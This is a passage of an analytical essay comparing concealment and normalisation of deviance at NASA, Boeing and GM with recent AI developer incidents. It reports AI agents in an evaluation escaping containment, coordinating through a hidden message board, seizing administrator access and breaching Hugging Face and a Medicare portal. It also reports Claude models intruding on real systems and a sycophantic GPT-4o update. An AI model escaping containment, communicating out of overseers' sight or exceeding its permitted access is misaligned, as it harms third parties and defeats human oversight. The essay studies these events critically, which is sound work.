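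Vaughan started with a similar suspicion and looked for broken rules as evidence of misconduct, as she explains in a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She studied three of the most controversial cases and found that the managers had acted "completely in accordance with NASA rules". For example, the commissioners had taken a waiver to mean that someone brushed a requirement aside, but their own report notes that every Criticality 1 component had to have one. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan describes how discovering her own mistakes led her to mistakes in the documentary record, and then to a revisionist account in which engineers and managers sincerely came to believe, one flight at a time, that the damage was an acceptable risk. Mulloy's defence fits this account well. He testified that temperature was an issue for his level, that his level had resolved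 it, and that it had required no waiver. Even Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, because tests suggested the second ring would seal in the first fraction of a second.

Vaughan's account has several weaknesses. The managers did not follow every rule. The launch constraint should have gone to the level above Marshall. NASA processed the 1983 waiver outside its formal control board, although members of the board signed it. Marshall never recorded the first erosion, which occurred in 1981, in its problem-tracking system.

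Some of the people who worked most closely on the joint also did not see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that the accepted position was mistaken and that a failure could cost lives. That October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" A shared culture cannot by itself explain why these men saw the danger and their managers did not. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that working engineers were under-represented at the Commission's hearings and that the Commission and journalists had mostly ignored Ray. That is a fair criticism, but Ray's early objections are also evidence that fewer people accepted the damage as normal than Vaughan's theory suggests.

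The Columbia investigation took a view of Challenger close to Vaughan's, but it is not independent support for hers. She worked on its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*.

Vaughan better explains how competent people kept flying between 1981 and 1985, but the Commission better explains the last night, when Thiokol reversed its written advice within half an hour without running a new test. Mulloy and Reinartz may have sincerely believed that the matter was closed, but Aldrich needed to know about it, so not telling him was suppression in the sense used here. The evidence does not establish that they concealed it. They told Lucas about the discussion, and Mulloy had asked Thiokol to put its recommendation in writing.

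### The same four mechanisms at AI developers?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that companies building frontier models are drifting in a similar way. They identify four mechanisms behind earlier disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They claim that all four are now present at AI developers. They add that because these mechanisms work through ordinary safety procedures, a company can complete every evaluation and still be heading for an accident.

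Barkett and colleagues use three historical cases, which are Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and confusing instruments misled the operators, who had grown used to handling minor faults informally. Barkett and colleagues are inconsistent about what the cases have in common. They write that the cases share a pattern that all four mechanisms made possible, but also that the mechanisms "appeared singly" in the past and occur together only in AI. If the mechanisms did appear singly, no earlier case shows what happens when they combine. The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a well-known rival explanation for Three Mile Island, that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Barkett and colleagues regard his theory as compatible with theirs.

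Developers compete with one another while the United States competes with China. Barkett and colleagues say this production pressure has shifted the burden of proof onto people who urge caution, as happened at NASA. The competition is real, but their evidence for the shift is weak. Three of the four works they cite for it date from 2014 to 2018, before today's frontier models existed, and one of those three is a theoretical model of an AI race. Better evidence would be minutes of a release meeting in which someone had to prove that a model was unsafe. Developers paused training and withheld releases in 2026, so they don't always give in to the pressure. That doesn't refute the argument, because NASA also grounded the shuttle over faults it took seriously while flying with those it had learned to accept.

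Barkett and colleagues argue that companies treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, which makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next model. A run of successes is some evidence of safety, though often weak, so they go too far in calling the inference logically invalid. The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last all returned safely, but at the 95 per cent confidence level that record is compatible with a risk of losing the shuttle as high as 12 per cent per flight. It was also weak evidence about a launch at 31°F, just as an older model's record is weak evidence about a more capable one.

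Their most concrete example is a July 2026 incident, reported by OpenAI, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. The incident is evidence that containment failed, but showing that earlier success caused the failure would require a record of someone at OpenAI relaxing a precaution because nothing had gone wrong before.

**Structural secrecy** can keep safety concerns from reaching the people who decide on a release, because safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives. This is plausible in any large company. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite researchers who left AI developers and said publicly that their employers put products before safety. But an executive can know about a concern and still give it low priority, so these departures are better evidence of production pressure than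 of information lost in the hierarchy.

Barkett and colleagues' factual case is strongest on weakened oversight. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied, while outsiders often lack the expertise to check. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the certification of the 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis. "Erosion" is the wrong word, though, because they also describe AI governance as embryonic. Oversight that was never strong can't have eroded, and returning to an earlier arrangement can't restore it.

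The whole argument has a similar difficulty, because a practice can be deviant only relative to a standard. Barkett and colleagues reply that in a young industry, whatever companies already do becomes the standard. That may be just as dangerous, but Vaughan described a different process. Her concept applies most clearly when a developer has written down a limit and then exceeded or changed it.

### What the failed cases can show

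Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and such investigations follow failures. They accept that the cases cannot show how often the four mechanisms lead to disaster. Suppose that 1 per cent of organisations running a hazardous technology have a catastrophe in a given decade, and that all of those show the four mechanisms beforehand. If 80 per cent of the others show them too, finding them at a company raises its estimated risk only from 1 to about 1.2 per cent. If only 20 per cent do, the estimated risk rises to nearly 5 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on how common the mechanisms are in organisations that stay safe, which researchers cannot estimate from three disasters.

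Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests the process is widespread, but if it is also widespread in safe organisations, it is a poorer predictor of disaster. Studying successful organisations would help more. Vaughan (2024) calls her book on air traffic control her "negative case" because that system mostly gets things right.

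Hindsight is a separate problem, because after an accident an investigator can trace a line of small decisions leading to it and leave out the hundreds that led nowhere. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full evidence for drift exists only after a failure, and that the departures and policy changes they cite are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose a test that can be applied before a disaster. If developers are learning, changes to their safety frameworks should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalising deviance, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the rules should become more permissive.

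Timing alone cannot show that a rival's release caused a revision, because if rivals release a major model every month, every revision will come within a month of one. A rival's release may also contain new safety information, and a company can loosen a rule for a good reason, such as learning that the rule blocked harmless models. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which events count, and have people who do not know the dates judge whether each revision made the rules stricter. If revisions then followed safety findings and made the rules stricter even when rivals were pulling ahead, that would count against Barkett and colleagues' argument.

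A developer's records would allow a more precise test of the comparison with Challenger, because they show whether the developer set a limit before or after seeing the result it applied the limit to. NASA set its 0.090-inch limit after the rings had begun to erode, and kept flying when a ring lost nearly twice that much. Suppose the invented developer writes down its 15 per cent limit before testing the next model, finds interference in 9 of 40 runs, which is above the limit, and holds the release until it has fixed the cause. If most developers did this when a launch date was close, the comparison would be wrong on its central point.

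## Deliberate concealment under a deadline

Whether Mulloy and Reinartz concealed the O-ring dispute from Aldrich depends on why they left it out of their telephone call. A person conceals, or deliberately suppresses, a safety finding if they know it, understand that it matters to someone else's decision, control whether the decision-maker learns of it, and withhold it to keep the decision-maker from finding out. This is concealment even if the person has no legal duty to disclose the finding, though a prosecutor will usually need to show such a duty or a misleading statement.

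### One unsent memo

Suppose the evaluator at the invented AI developer drafts a memo on the 10th about the six runs in which the model switched off its log. She never sends it, and the company releases the model on the 20th.

Perhaps she decided that the mock servers had caused the failures and that the memo was irrelevant. In that case she misjudged the result's importance but concealed nothing. Perhaps she thought the fault was real and left the memo in her drafts because she knew it would delay the launch. In that case she concealed the finding, even if she planned to send the memo on the 21st. Or perhaps her team lead told her not to write it up, and she stopped halfway. If he understood the result, he concealed it and she helped him. How much blame she deserves depends on what would have happened to her if she had refused and whether she could have gone to someone else.

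An investigator who finds only the draft cannot tell which of these happened. The draft's wording may establish *knowledge*. If the evaluator recommended holding the release, she understood why the result mattered when she wrote the draft. The lead's name on a mailing list shows only that he could have known. *Control* depends on who else could have informed the executive. If the results sat in a folder that the executive opened every week, the evaluator had little control over them.

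*Intent* is the hardest to prove, because few people put an order to keep quiet in writing. An investigator can look at what else the evaluator left out. Suppose five of her 20 results were unfavourable, and the four she omitted from her summary were all among those five. If she had chosen four at random, the probability that all would be unfavourable is about 1 in 970. The content of the results almost certainly influenced her choice, but she may honestly have found the bad ones less convincing, which would be dismissal in Rayner's sense. A false answer to a direct question is better evidence, because someone who has just been asked for a result can hardly think that nobody needs it.

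### A new system on an old aeroplane

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes software called MCAS as central to both crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

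The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. The system relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing. On both fatal flights, a sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, until the pilots could no longer recover.

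Boeing was competing with Airbus, which had announced a more efficient rival, the A320neo, in December 2010. Boeing launched the MAX the following August, updating a design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. In November 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air ordered 201 of them. Boeing's selling point was that 737 pilots could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without training in a simulator. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Staff therefore had a commercial reason to make any new system look minor, as well as a schedule to meet.

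Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. At about 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees if a pilot took four seconds to respond, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. MCAS could then activate again.

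The committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to check designs on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues dismissed some of the concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly, and the employee did not report them to the FAA.

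### What Boeing held back

The earliest evidence of intent is an email of 7 June 2013 about an internal Boeing meeting. It records a plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim, an existing function, to avoid stricter certification requirements and more pilot training. An authorised representative, who was supposed to represent the regulator, agreed to the plan. The description was not plainly false, and MCAS was still a small system in 2013, but the email shows that staff chose the description for its effect on the regulator.

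A Boeing document dated 30 March 2016, almost a year before certification, describes a simulator test in which MCAS activated when it should not have. A company test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell its customers or the FAA, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls inexcusable, though it accepts that no rule required disclosure. The test showed that a professional test pilot could miss the assumed time by a wide margin, and the FAA would surely have wanted to know that, even though one slow response does not show how most pilots would react. Boeing suppressed the result, but the committee's summary cites no message in which someone decided to hide it.

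Boeing's handling of a cockpit alert on the 737 MAX is a stronger case of deliberate concealment. The alert was meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and the FAA had certified it as a standard feature. Because of a software error, it worked only on planes whose buyers had paid for an optional display, and most of the fleet lacked that display. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and kept delivering planes. It didn't tell the FAA or pilots until after the first crash. Boeing later said it had not considered the alert necessary for safe flight. It may have believed this, but that doesn't explain why it didn't disclose that the planes it delivered differed from the design the FAA had approved.

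In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and feeling pressured does not mean that they hid anything. Still, the FAA depended on these employees to speak up. Its own staff also had doubts, and in a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49 per cent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

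### An admission without a trial

The best-proven concealment is much narrower than the "culture of concealment" the committee described. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. They had told the group about the original high-speed version and did not correct their account after learning in November 2016 that MCAS also worked at low speed. The group's July 2017 report omitted MCAS, as did pilots' manuals and training material.

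This admission contains all three elements. The pilots knew about the change, the group relied on them for its information, and Boeing attributed the case to their "intentional failure to inform" the group, in a statement that Inside Defense quoted. But the agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) also states that other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness about the expansion. The pilots' silence worked partly because those officials and the FAA group that set training requirements did not compare what they knew.

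Boeing also had an interest in limiting its admission to the conduct of two former employees. One of them, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, stood trial for defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him about the expansion, and the only jury to hear evidence about his intent acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal does not contradict the company's admission, because it concerned a different charge and means only that the jury had reasonable doubt.

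Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and in return prosecutors deferred the charge. AINonline's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) breaks this down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty, less than a tenth of the total. On 14 May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme against fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December. In 2025 the two sides reached a non-prosecution agreement, which California Insider valued at $1.1 billion, and in November the judge dismissed the charge without a trial.

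| Conduct | Evidence of intent | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Not telling the training group about MCAS's wider speed range | Boeing's admission | Concealment, proven by admission |
| Presenting MCAS as part of speed trim | An email giving the purpose | Deliberate, but whether it was deceptive is disputable |
| Not disclosing the faulty alert | Continued deliveries after discovery | Suppression; motive disputed |
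| Not disclosing the slow simulator response | None recorded | Suppression; motive disputed |
| Expanding MCAS without reclassifying it | None needed | Drift |

The expansion only partly resembles normalisation of deviance, because the MAX had not yet carried passengers and Boeing had no record of safe service to reassure its staff. They changed the system but kept the judgement they had made about the danger of a smaller version. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, but it becomes concealment once someone knows that the old judgement is out of date and lets a regulator rely on it.

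### General Motors: ten years without a launch date

General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. If the key slipped out of the "run" position, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) links more than 100 deaths to the switch.

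GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification. Other engineers knew cars were stalling but did not consider it a safety issue. Those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that a stall would also disable the airbags.

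GM staff told Valukas that cost should not be a factor once they had identified a safety problem, according to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*. Because they had not classified the switch problem as a safety issue, committees spent their time debating whether each repair was worth the money. Valukas's (2014) *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* describes two "best solutions" that engineers presented in March 2005, neither of which improved the switch.

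Hierarchy made the delay worse. The switch problem passed through so many committees that kept so few minutes that Valukas could not work out who had made the decisions. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* relays his account of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing. Such a meeting is harder to investigate than an open refusal, because everyone present can truthfully say they supported a repair.

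A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers came closer to the cause than GM's own staff had, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). By 2011 GM staff knew that airbags were repeatedly failing in the Chevrolet Cobalt and that the switch might be to blame. GM still did not treat the problem as urgent, even after its outside lawyers warned that it might have to pay punitive damages.

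The clearest concealment at GM involved the engineer who had approved the switch. In 2006 he authorised a stronger version but did not change the part number. Investigators spent years wondering why accident rates differed so much between model years that supposedly had the same switch. He later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found the difference, and GM took another ten months to begin the recall. The unchanged part number and the false answer are strong evidence that he knew of the change and controlled the information. Fortune (2014) calls the replacement secret, but the engineer told investigators that he did not recall making it, so his intent is inferred.

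Sources disagree on whether GM as a whole concealed the defect. Murphy (2014), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Tim Murphy*, says Valukas found no apparent cover-up or conspiracy, but Jennings and Trautman call it an elaborate cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, accused Valukas of omitting documents that showed senior managers treating stalling as a safety defect. If the accusation is correct, GM's main excuse fails, because senior managers knew what the engineers supposedly did not. WBOI (2014) reported that Valukas also had no access to employees of Delphi, which made the switch.

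In September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from its regulator, and the company forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 until February 2014. The charge of concealment is well founded for those two years, but the evidence from the preceding decade fits confusion and indifference better than a plan to conceal the defect.

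### Writing less down

GM's staff also learned to avoid creating evidence. In February 2005 the company warned dealers that the switch could cause a "stall". CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that the draft of a fuller bulletin that year used the same word, but the version sent to dealers and the regulator in December did not. The recorded motive was that staff considered "stall" a "hot" word that might suggest a safety problem. Without it, the bulletin lacked the one word that would have led dealers to take the fault seriously.

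A 2008 GM presentation taught employees which words to avoid when writing about possible defects, including "deathtrap" and "Hindenburg" but also "safety" and "serious". KSL's *GM recall investigation reveals banned words* reported that employees were to avoid "defect" because it could count as a legal admission. They were to write "does not perform to design" instead, according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*.

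Some of this was good advice. The presentation's model sentence about windscreen wipers gave the number of seconds they ran before stopping, which helps an engineer far more than "unbelievable engineering screw-up" does. But "does not perform to design" could describe either a minor fault, such as a rattling ashtray, or a switch that disables airbags. A useful rule would ban insults and require a sentence on what could happen to the driver. The presentation came after the decisions of 2004 to 2006, so it cannot explain them, but it shows that the company later taught a habit its staff already had.

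Some employees also took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. Valukas found no order against taking notes. Similarly, the evaluator in the case of the unsent memo may decide not to write because she assumes the legal department would object, even though nobody has told her not to. An investigator would then be unable to trace her motive to anyone else.

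In 1973 a GM engineer named Edward Ivey wrote a memo valuing a human life at $200,000. With 500 deaths a year in fuel fires, he put the cost to GM at $2.40 per car. Jennings and Trautman describe how an in-house lawyer found the memo in 1981 and wrote that it was among the documents that could harm GM most. When the memo and the lawyer's note came out in court in 1998, GM could no longer claim that Ivey's thinking had been purely his own. A Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion in another case the next year, though the judge reduced it. The lawyer's note damaged GM by showing that the company had understood the memo and wanted to keep it hidden. A note recording that GM had moved the fuel tank in response would have helped its defence, so the case is not a reason for companies to write less.

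### What a deadline adds

GM's ignition switch case shows that cost, hierarchy and fear of liability can hold a finding back for years without a launch date. A deadline makes speaking up much harder in the last days before it, whereas the cost of recalling a car already on sale grows slowly. GM sold more than 200,000 Cobalts a year from 2005 to 2007. If a repair had cost $50 per car, each year's delay would have added $10 million to the price of a recall, or about $190,000 a week. The weekly increase was too small to make anyone act, though each week of delay made the eventual admission a little worse.

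A deadline also gives people a specific decision to influence, which makes intent easier to form and to prove. Boeing staff wanted a favourable ruling on pilot training, and some of them wrote down how they meant to get it. GM staff had no equivalent decision to influence, so an investigator has to look for intent across ten years of meetings without minutes.

The 737 MAX is weaker evidence about schedule pressure than it is reputed to be. Two more years of development would not have removed the $1 million discount for Southwest, and the pilots' silence protected the promise about training more directly than it protected a date. The certification deadline cannot explain the silence about the faulty alert, because Boeing discovered that problem five months after certification. The schedule probably mattered most in 2016, when Boeing expanded MCAS during flight testing and would have found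 it hardest to fit in a redesign around both sensors or a new training course.

A deadline might even have helped at GM if it had applied to the decision about safety. American carmakers must notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. But the period begins only with that determination, so staff can postpone it indefinitely by calling the defect an "issue". If the period had begun on 28 February 2005, when GM warned its dealers about stalling, the company would have had to decide by 7 March whether the stalling was a safety defect.

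## What the record of AI developers shows

Investigators could reconstruct what happened inside Boeing and General Motors because they had the power to demand records. Similar investigations of AI developers have barely started. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August 2026, after the company's AI agents attacked another firm, and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Most of the public evidence so far comes from the companies' own reports, leaks to journalists and statements by former staff. Here, a claim is *admitted* if the developer has stated it, *documented* if an outsider can check it against a record, and *alleged* if it rests on someone's word and the developer disputes it or has not confirmed it.

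### Tests squeezed before a launch

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, three unnamed people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team said the team had fitted all the tests into a single week, and that this was not the best way to do it. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners.

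OpenAI has admitted that it compressed the testing, but the pressure remains an allegation. Nobody has identified a withheld result. If the short week did any damage, it was probably because testers with five working days skipped tests that needed ten, and so never looked for what those tests might have found.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders raise concerns, lists a similar allegation from April 2025. Anonymous insiders said OpenAI had cut the safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. When testers had six months, they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a test lasting days would have missed them. The insiders also said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. AIWI did not ask OpenAI for comment. Automation may have let OpenAI run the same tests in less time, and only a comparison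 of the old and new test plans could show whether it had dropped any.

In a post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI described a different failure. It had updated GPT-4o on 25 April and begun to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users who tried the update had liked it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' misgivings against the good results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

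OpenAI has admitted overriding the misgivings, which the people who made the decision apparently knew about. Like the managers who heard Roger Boisjoly the night before Challenger's launch, they had to weigh a concern that an expert could not quantify, and decision-makers tend to give such concerns less weight than numbers. OpenAI did not mention a deadline. The missing test for sycophancy is a separate matter, and nothing suggests that anyone avoided it on purpose.

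Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. The company said it had tested the model for safety and considered the first release experimental. The published dates show a delay in informing the public, but they do not show that Google's executives lacked the test results when they approved the release.

### What OpenAI staff noticed before the attack on Hugging Face

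In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well agents can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many used a shared software-storage service as a message board and reached outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, give the dates when staff noticed something was wrong.

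| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued through June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
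| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the storage service | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new finding | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began to stop the tests |
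| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. One team had seen the board about six weeks earlier, and the company's responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the incident. The information seems to have been lost twice, once between departments and once within the security operation.

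Neither account says whom the May team told, if anyone. If nobody told the leaders, the finding was *never passed on*. If a report mentioned the board in a line that nobody thought important, somebody had softened the finding or dismissed it. The phrase "not apparent" is compatible with both possibilities. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a Georgetown University criminological study of AI incidents, does not settle the question, because it states in one place that staff did not escalate the May signals and in another that escalation failed to produce an adequate response. OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated" early warnings, which is also compatible with either.

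On 27 June, by contrast, the finding did reach people who could advise on stopping the test, and they advised against stopping it. Agents that are supposed to attack software will set off security alarms, so the responders may have thought they had explained the alert once they traced it to ExploitGym. But the source of the alert did not explain why agents meant to work alone were talking to each other.

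### Why the tests resumed

According to OpenAI, the tests resumed because staff had closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the storage service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. Within about a day of the restart, agents were on the internet again, and on 8 July they set up a new board.

The repairs addressed the software faults that the July responders had diagnosed. They did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways around their restrictions and share what they found, because the people who approved the restart did not know the agents had been doing this since May. If they had known, they might have treated the storage service as one route among many and asked whether the agents would look for another. If staff thought of the incident as an outage, they may have decided in advance how serious it was, as NASA did when it classed foam as a maintenance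 problem.

OpenAI does not say in either of its accounts that a release date influenced the restart. The company used the tests to work out which safeguards its models needed, so a manager could reasonably have thought that a long interruption was also a risk.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it used them mainly on the agents its own staff used for programming and did not apply them to the ExploitGym runs. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off other safeguards to measure what the models could do, but that reason does not apply to monitoring, because reading an agent's reasoning doesn't make the agent less capable. This part of the case fits *never sought*, though there is no sign that anyone chose not to look in order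 to avoid bad news.

In the technical report, OpenAI says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post of the same day it says that they "should have". The difference is important because OpenAI concedes in the report only that staff had an opportunity to respond earlier, while in the blog post it accepts that they failed to do something expected of them.

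### How far outsiders could check

Almost all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day, but it looked mainly at the agents and not at the people. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to the METR report, OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not cover the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

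METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it marks. METR also admits it worried that embarrassing OpenAI might deter other developers from ever allowing outside investigations, and says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is a reason to trust METR's account of what the agents did, but also to expect voluntary investigations to word their findings gently.

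OpenAI's admissions are credible as far as they go, because companies rarely invent failures of their own. But a company can more easily admit a breakdown in communication than a decision by a named person. The published record also has gaps that bear on responsibility. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI's 37-page report leaves out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents.

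### A warning that did reach the top

OpenAI's reports describe warnings that were not escalated far enough, but in late September the New York Times reported on one that reached top executives. According to the article, which The Straits Times also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed the executives months before the attacks to say that the security around the company's models was inadequate. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. Independent researchers also reportedly found several security flaws at the company, which at first dismissed them. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

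If the executives read and understood the e-mails, this was an *override*, and it is the most direct evidence in the record that an AI developer put its schedule ahead of a safety warning. It is still an allegation, but it can be checked because e-mails have dates and recipients. It is unclear whether the measures the employees wanted would have stopped the agents.

The newspaper's account and OpenAI's concern different warnings, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest different remedies. OpenAI's response includes clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern. Those rules might have led the May team to tell the security leaders about the message board, but they wouldn't have helped the two employees, who had already taken their warning to top leadership.

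### Findings in transcripts that nobody had read

The attack on Hugging Face prompted other developers to search their own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises, in incidents dating back to April. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the exercises, which an outside partner had built, had left the connection open. In each incident, a single agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

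Anthropic had had the evidence since the spring, in transcripts that nobody had examined for this purpose. The case is hard to place in any classification of suppressed findings, because a transcript becomes a finding only when someone reads it. The closest category is *never sought*, although the company later delivered a finding and acted on it. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic knew in April and kept quiet.

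Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. It found three, and a later review found a fourth, which the company reported in September, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. If that review found everything, the first search caught three of the four incidents, but with so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. If Anthropic or any other company has searched its records only once and reports three incidents, that is therefore weak assurance that there were only three.

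The company's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to pursue what their developers intend. It based this partly on the models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that convenient belief. The July account was milder, but it would count as softening in the sense used here only if somebody already held the September view in July. More likely, the second analysis was better.

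On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The company knew of this in August and told the government on 10 September, a delay of 10 to 40 days depending on the day in August. It may have spent some of that time establishing what the agents had done, and officials will soon stop reading reports from a company that sends them every unverified suspicion. But the portal's operators were best placed to judge whether anyone was at risk, and they could not begin until they knew about the access. The report to the government was therefore *delivered late*. The three dates do not show whether OpenAI's own executives also heard late.

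Outsiders can occasionally find such incidents without a developer's help. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how Transluce, an independent laboratory, used a public web-scanning service's records to identify three occasions in May and June when agents probed public data providers for weaknesses after ordinary requests failed. Transluce linked two of them to OpenAI. The method works only when agents leave traces on someone else's systems, so it cannot reveal a test result that stays inside the company.

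### Findings that stopped the work

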